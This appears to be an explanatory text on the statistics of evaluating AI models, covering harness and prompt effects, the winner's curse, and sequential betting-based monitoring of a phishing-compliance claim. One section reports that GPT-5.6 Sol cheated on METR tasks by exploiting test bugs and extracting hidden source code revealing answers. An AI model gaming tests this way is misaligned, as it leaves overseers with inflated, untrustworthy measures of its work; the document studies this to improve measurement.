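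A tester can detect some other changes in the instrument by including a *control model* whose weights she keeps on her own computer. Suppose a commercial service falls from 60 to 57 per cent between March and June, while the control falls from 50 to 47. The control can't have changed, so the most likely explanation is that the test became harder or the grading stricter. If the control had stayed at 50, she would have stronger evidence that the service had become worse. The control's score has its own error, so subtracting its change from the service's makes the estimate less precise. If each change has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

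A control model doesn't reveal contamination, because its training ended before the tasks leaked. It can also miss a fault that affects only the commercial service, such as a harness that incorrectly parses the new version's output format. To find such a fault, the tester has to read some of the failed answers, which is how Chen and colleagues discovered the formatting marks around GPT-4's code.

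### Showing an ability and showing an improvement

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network built for practice. In 2026, one model completed a full attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model's weights) did so in 6 of 10.

These results are good evidence of ability, since one genuine success is enough to refute the claim that no model can complete the attack.

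The older checkpoint's 3 successes in ten runs and the newer one's 6 in ten are weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The results don't show that the checkpoints were equal either, because they are compatible with the newer one's success rate being anywhere from about 12 points lower to about 60 points higher. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 per cent, AISI would need more than 40 runs of each checkpoint.

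For someone defending a network, whether a model can carry out an attack at all may matter more than whether it has improved. If a model succeeds in 30 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker who can try ten times will succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time. Raising the model's success rate to 60 per cent increases the attacker's chance by less than three percentage points.

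## Results that vary with prompts, settings and scoring

A fair comparison between two versions of a model uses the same prompt, harness and scoring rule for both, because changing one of these can move a single version's score by tens of points. A score therefore describes a model under particular conditions. A general claim, such as "this model scores above 90 per cent", is incomplete without a *population of conditions*, meaning the prompts, settings and harnesses it covers and how much weight each one gets.

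### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, not only on the share of games it wins. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline results for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

The two results came from different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

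| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures are the best of six in each column, and they come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the adapter added 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Effort mattered a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter, where scores were close to the ceiling, so the effect of reasoning effort on Astra can't be stated without the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be luck, but the table has no confidence intervals to help readers judge.

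OpenAI had argued for the adapter's two features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the company turned them on. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI recommends testing its models with the settings it uses in its own products. The company gains from higher scores, but its recommendation is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how the product will perform. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a shared interface lets people compare models from different companies.

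Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the improvement between models. OpenAI announced Astra's 99.9 per cent at launch in a sentence that didn't name the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure was then repeated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which is still a large gain of about 55 points, but well short of the 92 points that the mixed comparison implies.

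### Typical, best and worst results

Suppose somebody claims that GPT-6 Astra scores at least 90 per cent on these games. The twelve results in the table support the claim, refute it or leave it open, depending on what it means:

- *Best achievable.* Astra scores at least 90 per cent under some condition. The 99.9 supports this.
- *Worst case.* Astra scores at least 90 per cent under every condition. The 17.5 refutes this.
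- *Typical use.* Astra averages at least 90 per cent over the conditions in which people use it. This depends on how often they use each one.

If each of the twelve conditions counts equally, the average is 71.5 per cent and the typical-use claim is false. If nine tenths of use goes through something like the adapter, with effort levels equally common within each harness, the average is about 93 per cent and the claim is true. The break-even point is about 85 per cent. In general, if condition j makes up a share q_j of use and the model scores s_j in it, the average is

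average over use = Σ_j q_j × s_j

Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, stresses that these shares of use define what the tester is estimating, and that the tester can choose separately how many trials to run in each condition. She might run half her trials in a condition that accounts for a tenth of use because she expects problems there. To estimate the average over use, she weights each result from that condition by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each of the others by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

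Customers mostly care about typical use. Someone who claims that a model cannot do something has to make a serious effort to elicit its best achievable result. A company whose service faces hostile users should worry about the worst case.

### Wording, tasks and repeated runs

A tester who wants an average over many wordings of a prompt needs to know how much of her error comes from the wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of an average score into parts. For a single model with a fixed temperature and grader, N tasks, V wordings and R runs of every combination, the formula reduces to

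variance = σ²_task/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_task×wording/(N × V) + σ²_run/(N × V × R)

Each σ is a standard deviation. The task term measures how much tasks vary in difficulty, and the wording term measures how much wordings vary in their results across all tasks. The combined term covers wordings that help with some tasks and hurt with others. The last term measures variation between runs of the same prompt.

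The wording term does not depend on N or R. If scores vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, a tester who uses one wording has that 5-point uncertainty no matter how many samples she draws. Averaging over 25 randomly chosen wordings reduces it to 5/√25, or 1 point.

Suppose that a model solves 55 per cent of tasks on average. The standard deviations are 40 points for tasks, 5 for wordings, 15 for the combination and 25 for repeated runs. Five possible designs then have these standard errors:

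| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, one wording | 400 | 5.6 points |
| 400 tasks, one wording, 25 runs each | 10,000 | 5.4 points |
| 40,000 tasks, one wording | 40,000 | 5.0 points |
| 400 tasks, split evenly among 25 wordings | 400 | 2.7 points |
| 400 tasks, each in all 25 wordings | 10,000 | 2.3 points |

The tester can halve her error without a single extra run, just by giving different tasks different wordings.

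If she uses one wording and calculates an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval from 400 results, it will extend about 5 points either way. Such intervals contain the average score over all wordings only about 61 per cent of the time. With 40,000 results, the interval shrinks to half a point either way and contains that average about 8 per cent of the time, because it has narrowed around the score for her wording. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. When a single grading model and a single wording replaced the voters, 95 per cent intervals based on 2,000 matches were right only 78 per cent of the time.

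If a claim names the exact prompt wording, that wording is part of the claim and adds no error. Similarly, a claim can cover only the tasks tested or a wider population of tasks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the US standards agency's February 2026 publication, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the score on the questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, the score on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

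A company that uses one prompt wording gets that wording's result, which may differ from the average across wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about models that grade answers. Each deployment uses one wording of the grading instructions, and rerunning that wording shows only the sampling noise.

Giving two models the same wordings, like giving them the same tasks, removes any effect that the models share, but a wording or harness can still happen to suit one model better than the other. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and estimated that this effect has a standard deviation of 3.5 points per model. In a single harness, the gap between two equally good models would therefore have a standard deviation of about 5 points from this source alone.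 The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same tasks, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The order of two neighbouring models on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the higher-ranked one is better.

### Estimating the components

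A tester rarely knows these standard deviations in advance. A *multilevel model*, also called a mixed model, estimates them from a pilot study. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + task effect + wording effect + task-by-wording effect + run-to-run noise

The effects of particular tasks and wordings count as random draws from wider populations, and the model estimates how spread out those populations are.

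In a simple case she can do this by hand. Suppose she runs ten wordings once each on the same 400 tasks, and their average scores have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. With the figures above, the last two terms would produce a standard deviation of √((15² + 25²)/400), or about 1.5 points, even if all the wordings were equally good. Subtracting the variances gives 5.2² − 1.5² ≈ 25, so the wordings themselves have a standard deviation of about 5 points.

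She needs repeated runs to separate the last two terms. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per combination and points out that the noise cannot be calculated from only one. When answers are either right or wrong, statisticians usually add the effects on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

NIST fitted statistical models of this type to the results of 22 leading language models. A group of these language models averaged about 83 per cent on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies, but their answers to any one question varied more from run to run in the fallacy set. NIST's method often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires extra assumptions about the data.

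At least some of Mirzadeh and colleagues' evidence that models fail on altered arithmetic problems depended on the prompt format. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed their benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, with a multilevel model and tried other prompt formats. With a simpler prompt, the drop in accuracy on altered problems remained significant in only two small models, phi-2 and gemma-2b. For phi-2, the p-value rose from 0.021 to 0.147 after correction for the number of tests.

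### Are newer models less sensitive to wording?

The largest reported differences between prompts come from old models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to changes in the prompt than the base models they came from, and that adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity substantially.

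Some of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how their answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when software scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether the replies were correct. Human annotators largely agreed with the second model's judgments.

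However, a model's average accuracy can stay steady across prompts while its answers to individual questions vary. On GPQA Diamond, a harder benchmark, the annotators gave Gemma-2 the same verdict in all 12 templates for only 52 per cent of the questions. This variation hardly matters for a claim about average accuracy, but it matters to a user who asks a question once.

Some of the variation in Messing's results also came from scoring. On the knowledge test MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance in the average. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran too long and were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70 per cent. On a safety benchmark, the choice of grading model contributed 43.8 per cent of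 the variance, and wording by itself contributed less than 0.5 per cent. Using a grading model may therefore remove one source of error but add another. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends measuring a grading model's sensitivity to wording before relying on it.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models were still sensitive to typos, stray spaces and other changes that left the meaning of questions intact in six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, close to the 9.4-point drop for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7.

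These figures probably overstate the problem a little. Each is the largest drop among several changes, so it is partly due to chance, and the team ran each test only once. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and most people would use more for hard questions. But reasoning may not help much. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, the average loss from three of the most damaging changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

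The newest measurements are more encouraging, at least for one narrow task. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens in a game and an even chance of 20 or nothing. They looked for the sure amount that a model valued as highly as the gamble, then reworded the question in 68 ways and varied how they presented it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash that amount hardly moved. For Claude Opus 5 it moved by about 0.9 tokens across most of the rewordings, and by 1.5 depending on whether the model saw the choices together or separately. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable, but its figures measure spread, so Opus 5 was the least stable.)

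Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more consistent because they calculate the average payoff. If so, the result may not carry over to questions that calculation can't settle. Consistency is also not always desirable. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well models assess software requirements and found that Claude Opus 4.7 varied far more between runs than Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.1 was consistent only because its behaviour had collapsed.

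Models have probably become less sensitive to wording since 2023, mainly on questions with a definite answer and when the scoring accepts any correct reply. Sensitivity still varies too much between tasks for a tester to assume that wording will have little effect on her own.

### Choosing the best of twenty prompts

Testers can also exploit variation between prompts, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each on 100 separate tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50 per cent. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about

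50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59 per cent

When researchers try several prompts and report only the best result, that result tends to overstate how well the prompt works. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. If only one prompt were tested, 59 successes in 100 would be enough to reject the null hypothesis of a 50 per cent success rate, with a one-sided p-value of 0.044. But if 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, the chance that at least one of them scores 59 or more is about 60 per cent.

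Usually some prompts really are better than others. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise in their scores does too, the winner will score about 63 per cent on average and have a true rate of about 57, so half its lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompt and keep the best rewrite. The researchers chose the rewrites on sets of 8 to 256 tasks, checked them on held-out tasks, and found a winner's curse of about the size that such calculations predict.

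Developers can do the same with whole models. Messing cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the top score. For his sample, which had a median of 163 matches per model, he estimates that noise in the human votes alone would give the best of 27 equally good variants an extra 45 points on the site's rating scale. He projects only about 10 points at the number of votes a model typically has at launch. The winner's curse is a problem mainly when each candidate has had a small test.

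*Held-out confirmation* removes the bias. The developer freezes the winning prompt and runs it once on new tasks. If the prompt's true rate is 50 per cent, its chance of reaching 59 per cent on 400 new tasks is below 1 in 1,000. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that new data are necessary even though choosing a prompt trains nothing, because the bias comes from using the same data to choose and to evaluate. The confirmation works only once, because a developer who dislikes the result and tries another prompt on the same 400 tasks is now using those tasks to choose a prompt.

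If a researcher has no unused tasks on which to confirm her result, she should at least report every prompt she tried. Readers need to know how many she tried to apply the Bonferroni correction, which for the best of 20 prompts raises the threshold for significance from 59 successes in 100 to 65.

Scoring rules, exclusions, harnesses and grading models also each give researchers another chance to get a favourable result. Baumann and colleagues, cited by Messing, studied research that uses language models to label data. They found that dishonest researchers could have reversed the direction of 68 per cent of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt to suit themselves. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that statistically correcting leaderboard scores reduced their inflation but still left nearly tied models hard to rank.

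### Three ways to count cheating

The choice of scoring rule changed METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold. METR detected more cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids, than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

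| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the tester discards those attempts and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above the 50 per cent success rate that defines the time horizon.

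Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, which is what a customer would want to know, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the checks. Neither shows whether the model could have done the task honestly, because a cheating attempt provides no evidence either way. Discarding those attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. In METR's case, it also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

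The rule also affects rankings. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A claim that the time horizon is above four hours fits all three treatments, but a claim that it is above 100 hours depends on the rule.

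METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This was sensible, but the conclusion therefore rests largely on evidence from outside the test. METR also suspects that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of its tasks affect how often a model cheats. If so, a tester would have to vary the wording as well as the scoring rule to learn how much the estimate can vary.

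### Does a chatbot have politics without its users?

For some traits, the whole difficulty may be deciding which population of conditions to test. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) raised this possibility in slides criticising a study that reported a left-leaning bias in ChatGPT. The study presented statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people" as multiple-choice questions and used a further trick to make the model give an opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor hypothesise that a chatbot's political bias is not "a construct that exists independently of a population of users".

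A measure of political bias averages the lean of many of a model's replies, and those replies depend on what people ask and how they ask it. No list of questions is the natural one to use, so a researcher who writes her own list is choosing the weights in the average. With different weights, she might have found a different bias, or none.

One reply is that any average depends on the population it is taken over. A model's accuracy depends on the questions it is asked, and people routinely measure it by stating which questions they mean. The model's tendency to give certain replies to each possible prompt exists without any users, who are needed only to turn those tendencies into a single number. On this view, "ChatGPT is biased" is incomplete until it specifies the users, topic and date, as in "ChatGPT's replies to American users' questions about tax leaned left in November 2026", which can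 be tested.

Another reply is that the weights may not matter. Suppose a tester scores the political lean of a chatbot's replies to three groups of users, where positive scores mean left-leaning, and finds +2, +4 and +7. Any mixture of these groups has an average between +2 and +7, so the chatbot leans left on average. If she instead finds −3 for one group and +6 for another, the average is positive only when the second group makes up more than a third of users, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that chatbot.

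Hait describes how to test a claim over a whole set of mixtures like this. The tester checks each group separately and accepts the general claim only if every test supports it. She can run each test at the usual 5 per cent level without a Bonferroni correction, because if the general claim is false, it is false for at least one group, and that group's test will wrongly support it at most 5 per cent of the time.

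Evidence about other traits suggests that the effect of the prompt depends on the trait. Most of the models Mikaelson and colleagues tested had nearly the same attitude to a simple gamble however the question was worded. But *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared models' preferences across fifty prompts and found features that a model favoured under some prompts and disfavoured under others. Neither study measured political bias, which is probably more like a subjective preference than a gamble whose value a model can calculate.

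These replies don't remove the practical objection that a tester can check only the groups and questions she thinks of, while real users argue back, mention their own opinions and ask about politics indirectly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want AI companies to publish transparency reports and researchers to collect records of real use. Without such data, a forced-choice test is evidence only of how the model answers when it must pick from a fixed list. That may be enough for a company whose software makes the model choose this way, but it is poor evidence about what ordinary users read.

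## Testing a claim repeatedly while the model is updated

A company may claim that its assistant complies with at most 1 in 100 phishing requests. That claim still applies after a tester has checked it, but the company may have updated the model since, so she has good reason to test again. However, if she keeps repeating an ordinary test, she will eventually reject the claim even if it is true.

### Why repeated ordinary tests fail

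Suppose the claim is true and she runs a new, independent test every day for a month, each with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

A Bonferroni correction would bring this below 5 per cent, but she would have to decide in advance how many tests to run. Each day's test would also leave out the evidence from earlier days.

She could instead add each day's results to the earlier ones, recalculate a single p-value, and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05. Statisticians call this *peeking*. Successive p-values share most of their data, so the false alarm rate rises more slowly than with separate tests. For a standard two-sided test, it is about 19 per cent after ten equally spaced looks. But the rate keeps rising, and someone who peeks for ever is certain to reject a true null hypothesis, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point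 out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

Van Meer and Koning (2025) explain in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* that the guarantee behind an ordinary p-value holds only if the data don't influence the number of observations. A tester who stops once the p-value is low enough violates this condition, because the number of observations then depends on the data.

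### Evidence as winnings from a bet

The tester can also measure evidence by betting, which allows peeking. Suppose she starts with $1 and bets against the company's claim, on terms that give her no expected profit if the claim is true. If she becomes rich anyway, the claim is probably false.

The amount she holds after a bet is an *e-value*, a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The chance that it reaches 20 under the null hypothesis is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would raise its expected value above 1.

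For the phishing claim, she could multiply her money by 3 whenever the assistant complies and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, whenever it refuses. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome at a compliance rate of 3 per cent divided by its probability at 1 per cent. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, she loses money on average.

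After 100 trials, she has about $0.13 if there were no compliant replies, about $11 if there were four, and about $35 if there were five. For a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 1/0.05, or $20, so she needs at least five compliant replies to reject the claim.

Her running total is an *e-process*, a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever she looks at it or stops. If M_t is her money after trial t, the definition requires that, under the null hypothesis, her expected money be at most 1 at whatever point she stops, even if she uses the results so far to decide when. *Ville's inequality*, published in 1939, then gives

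P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

where α is the false alarm rate she will accept. Van Meer and Koning put it in gambling terms: in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most a half.

This freedom to stop means she needs more compliant replies to reject the claim after 500 trials. In the original test, she planned 500 trials and rejected the claim at 10 compliant replies. In the betting version, 10 in 500 would leave her with only about $2.70. She would need 12, which gives about $25. But she could reject the claim after 100 trials if five replies were compliant by then, or continue past 500 if the evidence was still unclear.

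How quickly the money grows depends on the true compliance rate, p. The average growth in its logarithm per trial is

p × ln 3 + (1 − p) × ln(0.97/0.99)

At this average growth, she reaches $20 after about 85 trials if the true rate is 5 per cent, 230 if it is 3 per cent and 1,500 if it is 2 per cent. Below about 1.8 per cent the average growth is negative, so this bet will usually lose money against an assistant that complies 1.5 per cent of the time, even though that assistant breaks the company's promise. She can prepare for smaller breaches by splitting her dollar among several bets, each designed for a different rate, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process.

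### Why updates do not invalidate the test

The calculation remains valid if the provider changes the model between trials, as long as the null hypothesis is that the probability of compliance at every trial, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 1 per cent.

Let p_t be that probability at trial t. Before the trial, her expected money after it is

M_{t−1} × [3p_t + (0.97/0.99)(1 − p_t)] ≈ M_{t−1} × (0.980 + 2.020 p_t)

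If p_t is at most 0.01, the expression in brackets is at most 1, so she cannot expect to gain on any trial.

To see why Ville's inequality holds, suppose she stops when she reaches $20, or after n trials if she hasn't reached it by then. She started with $1 and no bet was favourable, so her expected money when she stops is at most $1. Her money is never negative, so this expected value is also at least $20 times the chance that she reached $20. That chance is therefore at most 1 in 20, however large n is.

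The proof does not require p_t to be the same from one trial to the next. The provider could replace the model every night without telling anyone, or update it in response to the tester's own results. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, prove the same result for any loss between 0 and 1. Their formula for the bettor's money is

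M_t = Π_i [1 + λ_i (z_i − ε)]

where z_i is the loss on trial i, ε is the claimed limit and λ_i is the stake. The phishing bet is the case in which z_i is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, ε is 0.01 and λ_i is always about 2.02.

The tester may change her stake as she learns, but she must set each stake before seeing the result it applies to. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) considers models that keep training while in use. It warns that running a sequential test afterwards on the outputs such a system released is invalid, because the bets must depend only on the same past information that drives the model's updates.

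She needs a new random request for every trial, because the probability that matters is the one "given everything that has happened so far". Suppose she again sends each request ten times at a temperature so low that the replies always agree. Once the assistant has complied with a request, the probability that it complies with each repeat is 100 per cent, even if it complies with only 1 per cent of all possible requests. A single request that it complies with would multiply her money by 3^10, or about 59,000.

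### A breach at one moment or over a whole month

A rejection shows that the compliance rate was above 1 per cent at some point, but the average over a longer period may have been lower. Three null hypotheses are easy to confuse:

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|
| Every trial: the rate given the past is always at most 1 per cent | At some point the rate was above 1 per cent |
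| Running average: the average of the rates so far is always at most 1 per cent | At some point the average to date was above 1 per cent |
| Whole period: the average over all of November's trials is at most 1 per cent | November's average was above 1 per cent |

Suppose the assistant never complies in the first 2,000 trials, and an update then raises its compliance rate to 5 per cent for the last 500. The running average reaches exactly 1 per cent at the last trial and never exceeds it, so only the every-trial hypothesis is false. If the tester starts betting at trial 2,001, she will typically reach $20 about 85 trials later. She can then report that the assistant exceeded the limit after the update, but not that its average over the whole series exceeded it.

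If she uses the same multipliers from the first trial, reaching $20 also refutes the running-average hypothesis. This is because, for a given average rate, the product of the expected multipliers is largest when the rate is constant, and even then it is at most 1 if the average is within the limit. This bound no longer holds if she changes her stakes, because she could then bet more while the rate was high than while it was low.

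A claim about November's average is harder to reject early. Suppose the assistant complies with the first 10 of 1,000 requests and refuses the rest. After three trials the tester has $27, but November's average will be exactly 1 per cent, as the company promised. She has to wait until the end of the month, when she will have about a hundredth of a cent. A company can therefore keep a promise about the monthly average even if its assistant does badly on some days.

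### Combining evidence over versions

A provider may replace a model version before anyone has gathered enough evidence about it. E-values let a tester carry evidence from one version to the next.

Suppose an evaluator tests three successive versions of a model and gets e-values of 4, 3 and 2. None reaches 20, the threshold for rejection at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. But if each is a valid e-value given the results for the earlier versions, she can multiply them and get 24. In betting terms, she reinvests her winnings from one version in the next. Since 24 is above the threshold, she can reject the hypothesis that every version met the claim.

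The product does not show which version failed. The version with the e-value of 4 is the most likely one, but three compliant replies in 100 trials would give an e-value nearly that high, and that result is not very surprising if the true rate is 1 per cent. If she checks all three versions and wants to claim that a particular one failed, she could use a Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold for each version to 60.

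She must also include every version she tested. If a fourth version gave an e-value of 0.1, the product would be 2.4, and leaving that version out because of its result would invalidate the test. The combined result is most useful to a regulator assessing a company's promise that all its releases will stay within a limit, but a customer deciding whether to use the latest version needs evidence about that version.

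### Detecting a change after a long clean record

Good behaviour in the past makes a new problem harder to detect. If the assistant refuses 500 requests in a row, the tester's $1 shrinks to about 1/27,000 of a dollar. If an update then raises the compliance rate to 5 per cent, she first has to win back her losses. At the average growth rate, she needs about 370 further trials to reach $20, compared with 85 if she had started afresh after the update. If the update came after 5,000 refusals, she would need nearly 3,000 further trials.

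Timans and colleagues reduce the bettor's loss by varying the stake. Their rule bets nothing while the model's average loss so far is below the limit, and more as the average rises above it. The bettor then keeps her money through a long clean period, but can be slow to start betting when the model gets worse. If the model's average loss rises to 5 per cent after 500 clean trials, the overall average would typically take another 125 trials to reach the 1 per cent limit. Using only recent observations to set the stake shortens the wait.

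If the provider announces an update, the simplest solution is to start a new test with a new dollar. *Changepoint methods* are for unannounced changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they should be central to monitoring deployed models because they could detect abrupt shifts in refusals and other safety behaviour.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build such methods from e-processes. A new bettor with $1 joins at every trial, in case the change has just happened. The *CUSUM* method follows the richest bettor, and the *Shiryaev–Roberts* method adds up everybody's money. If m_t is the multiplier for trial t, the totals are

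CUSUM: M_t = max(M_{t−1}, 1) × m_t

Shiryaev–Roberts: M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) × m_t

Neither method requires knowing when the change happened. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors appear to be the first changepoint methods with a proven limit on false alarms for many problems where nobody can specify the form of the data's distribution.

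However, that limit differs from the one in Ville's inequality. New money keeps entering the game, so a false alarm will eventually occur. The threshold instead controls the *average run length*, the average number of trials before a false alarm. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 trials. With the phishing multipliers, the Shiryaev–Roberts total would pass 20 after 27 refusals in a row. A tester who runs 100 trials a day and wants at least 100 days between false alarms on average needs a threshold of 10,000.

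She can keep the 5 per cent limit on ever raising a false alarm if she divides one dollar among the bettors instead of giving each a new one. For example, she could choose 1,000 starting points, ten trials apart, and give each bettor a tenth of a cent. The table compares the approaches for a rise in compliance from zero to 5 per cent, at average growth:

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Trials needed after 500 clean trials | Trials needed after 5,000 clean trials |
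|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start, threshold 20 | At most a 5 per cent chance of ever having one | 370 | 2,960 |
| One dollar divided among 1,000 starting points, threshold 20 | At most a 5 per cent chance of ever having one | 280 | 280 |
| CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | At least 10,000 trials on average before one | 260 | 260 |
| New bet started exactly at the change, threshold 20 | At most a 5 per cent chance for that bet | 85 | 85 |

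The divided dollar works this well only for changes within the 10,000 trials that its starting points cover, whereas CUSUM can run indefinitely. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods that limit the probability of a false alarm often detect real changes later than methods that limit the frequency of false alarms.

For a company, limiting how often false alarms occur is usually better than limiting the chance of ever raising one, because an occasional false alarm takes up an engineer's afternoon, while a late alarm leaves customers with a faulty model. A regulator who intends to fine the company has more reason to limit the chance of ever making a false accusation.

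### Letting the auditor choose what to test

So far the tester has drawn her requests at random. A skilled auditor will usually follow up on failures instead. If a model gets two chemistry questions wrong, she asks more about chemistry. The resulting scores are a poor measure of the model's average performance, because she chose questions the model was likely to get wrong.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues work out what an audit of this kind can establish. They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of use and on which the model's average score is below a threshold. In their experiments the minimum share is 5 per cent. They then test two opposed null hypotheses:

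- *The model's null*: no failure mode exists.
- *The auditor's null*: by the end of a stated budget of m observations, the auditor's strategy will have settled on groups where the model scores below the threshold.

Rejecting the model's null shows that the model has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means that the model has passed this audit. The two nulls cannot both be true, because the auditor cannot settle on a failure mode if none exists, so the researchers can test both at the 5 per cent level without a Bonferroni correction. Both nulls can be false if the auditor misses an existing failure mode.

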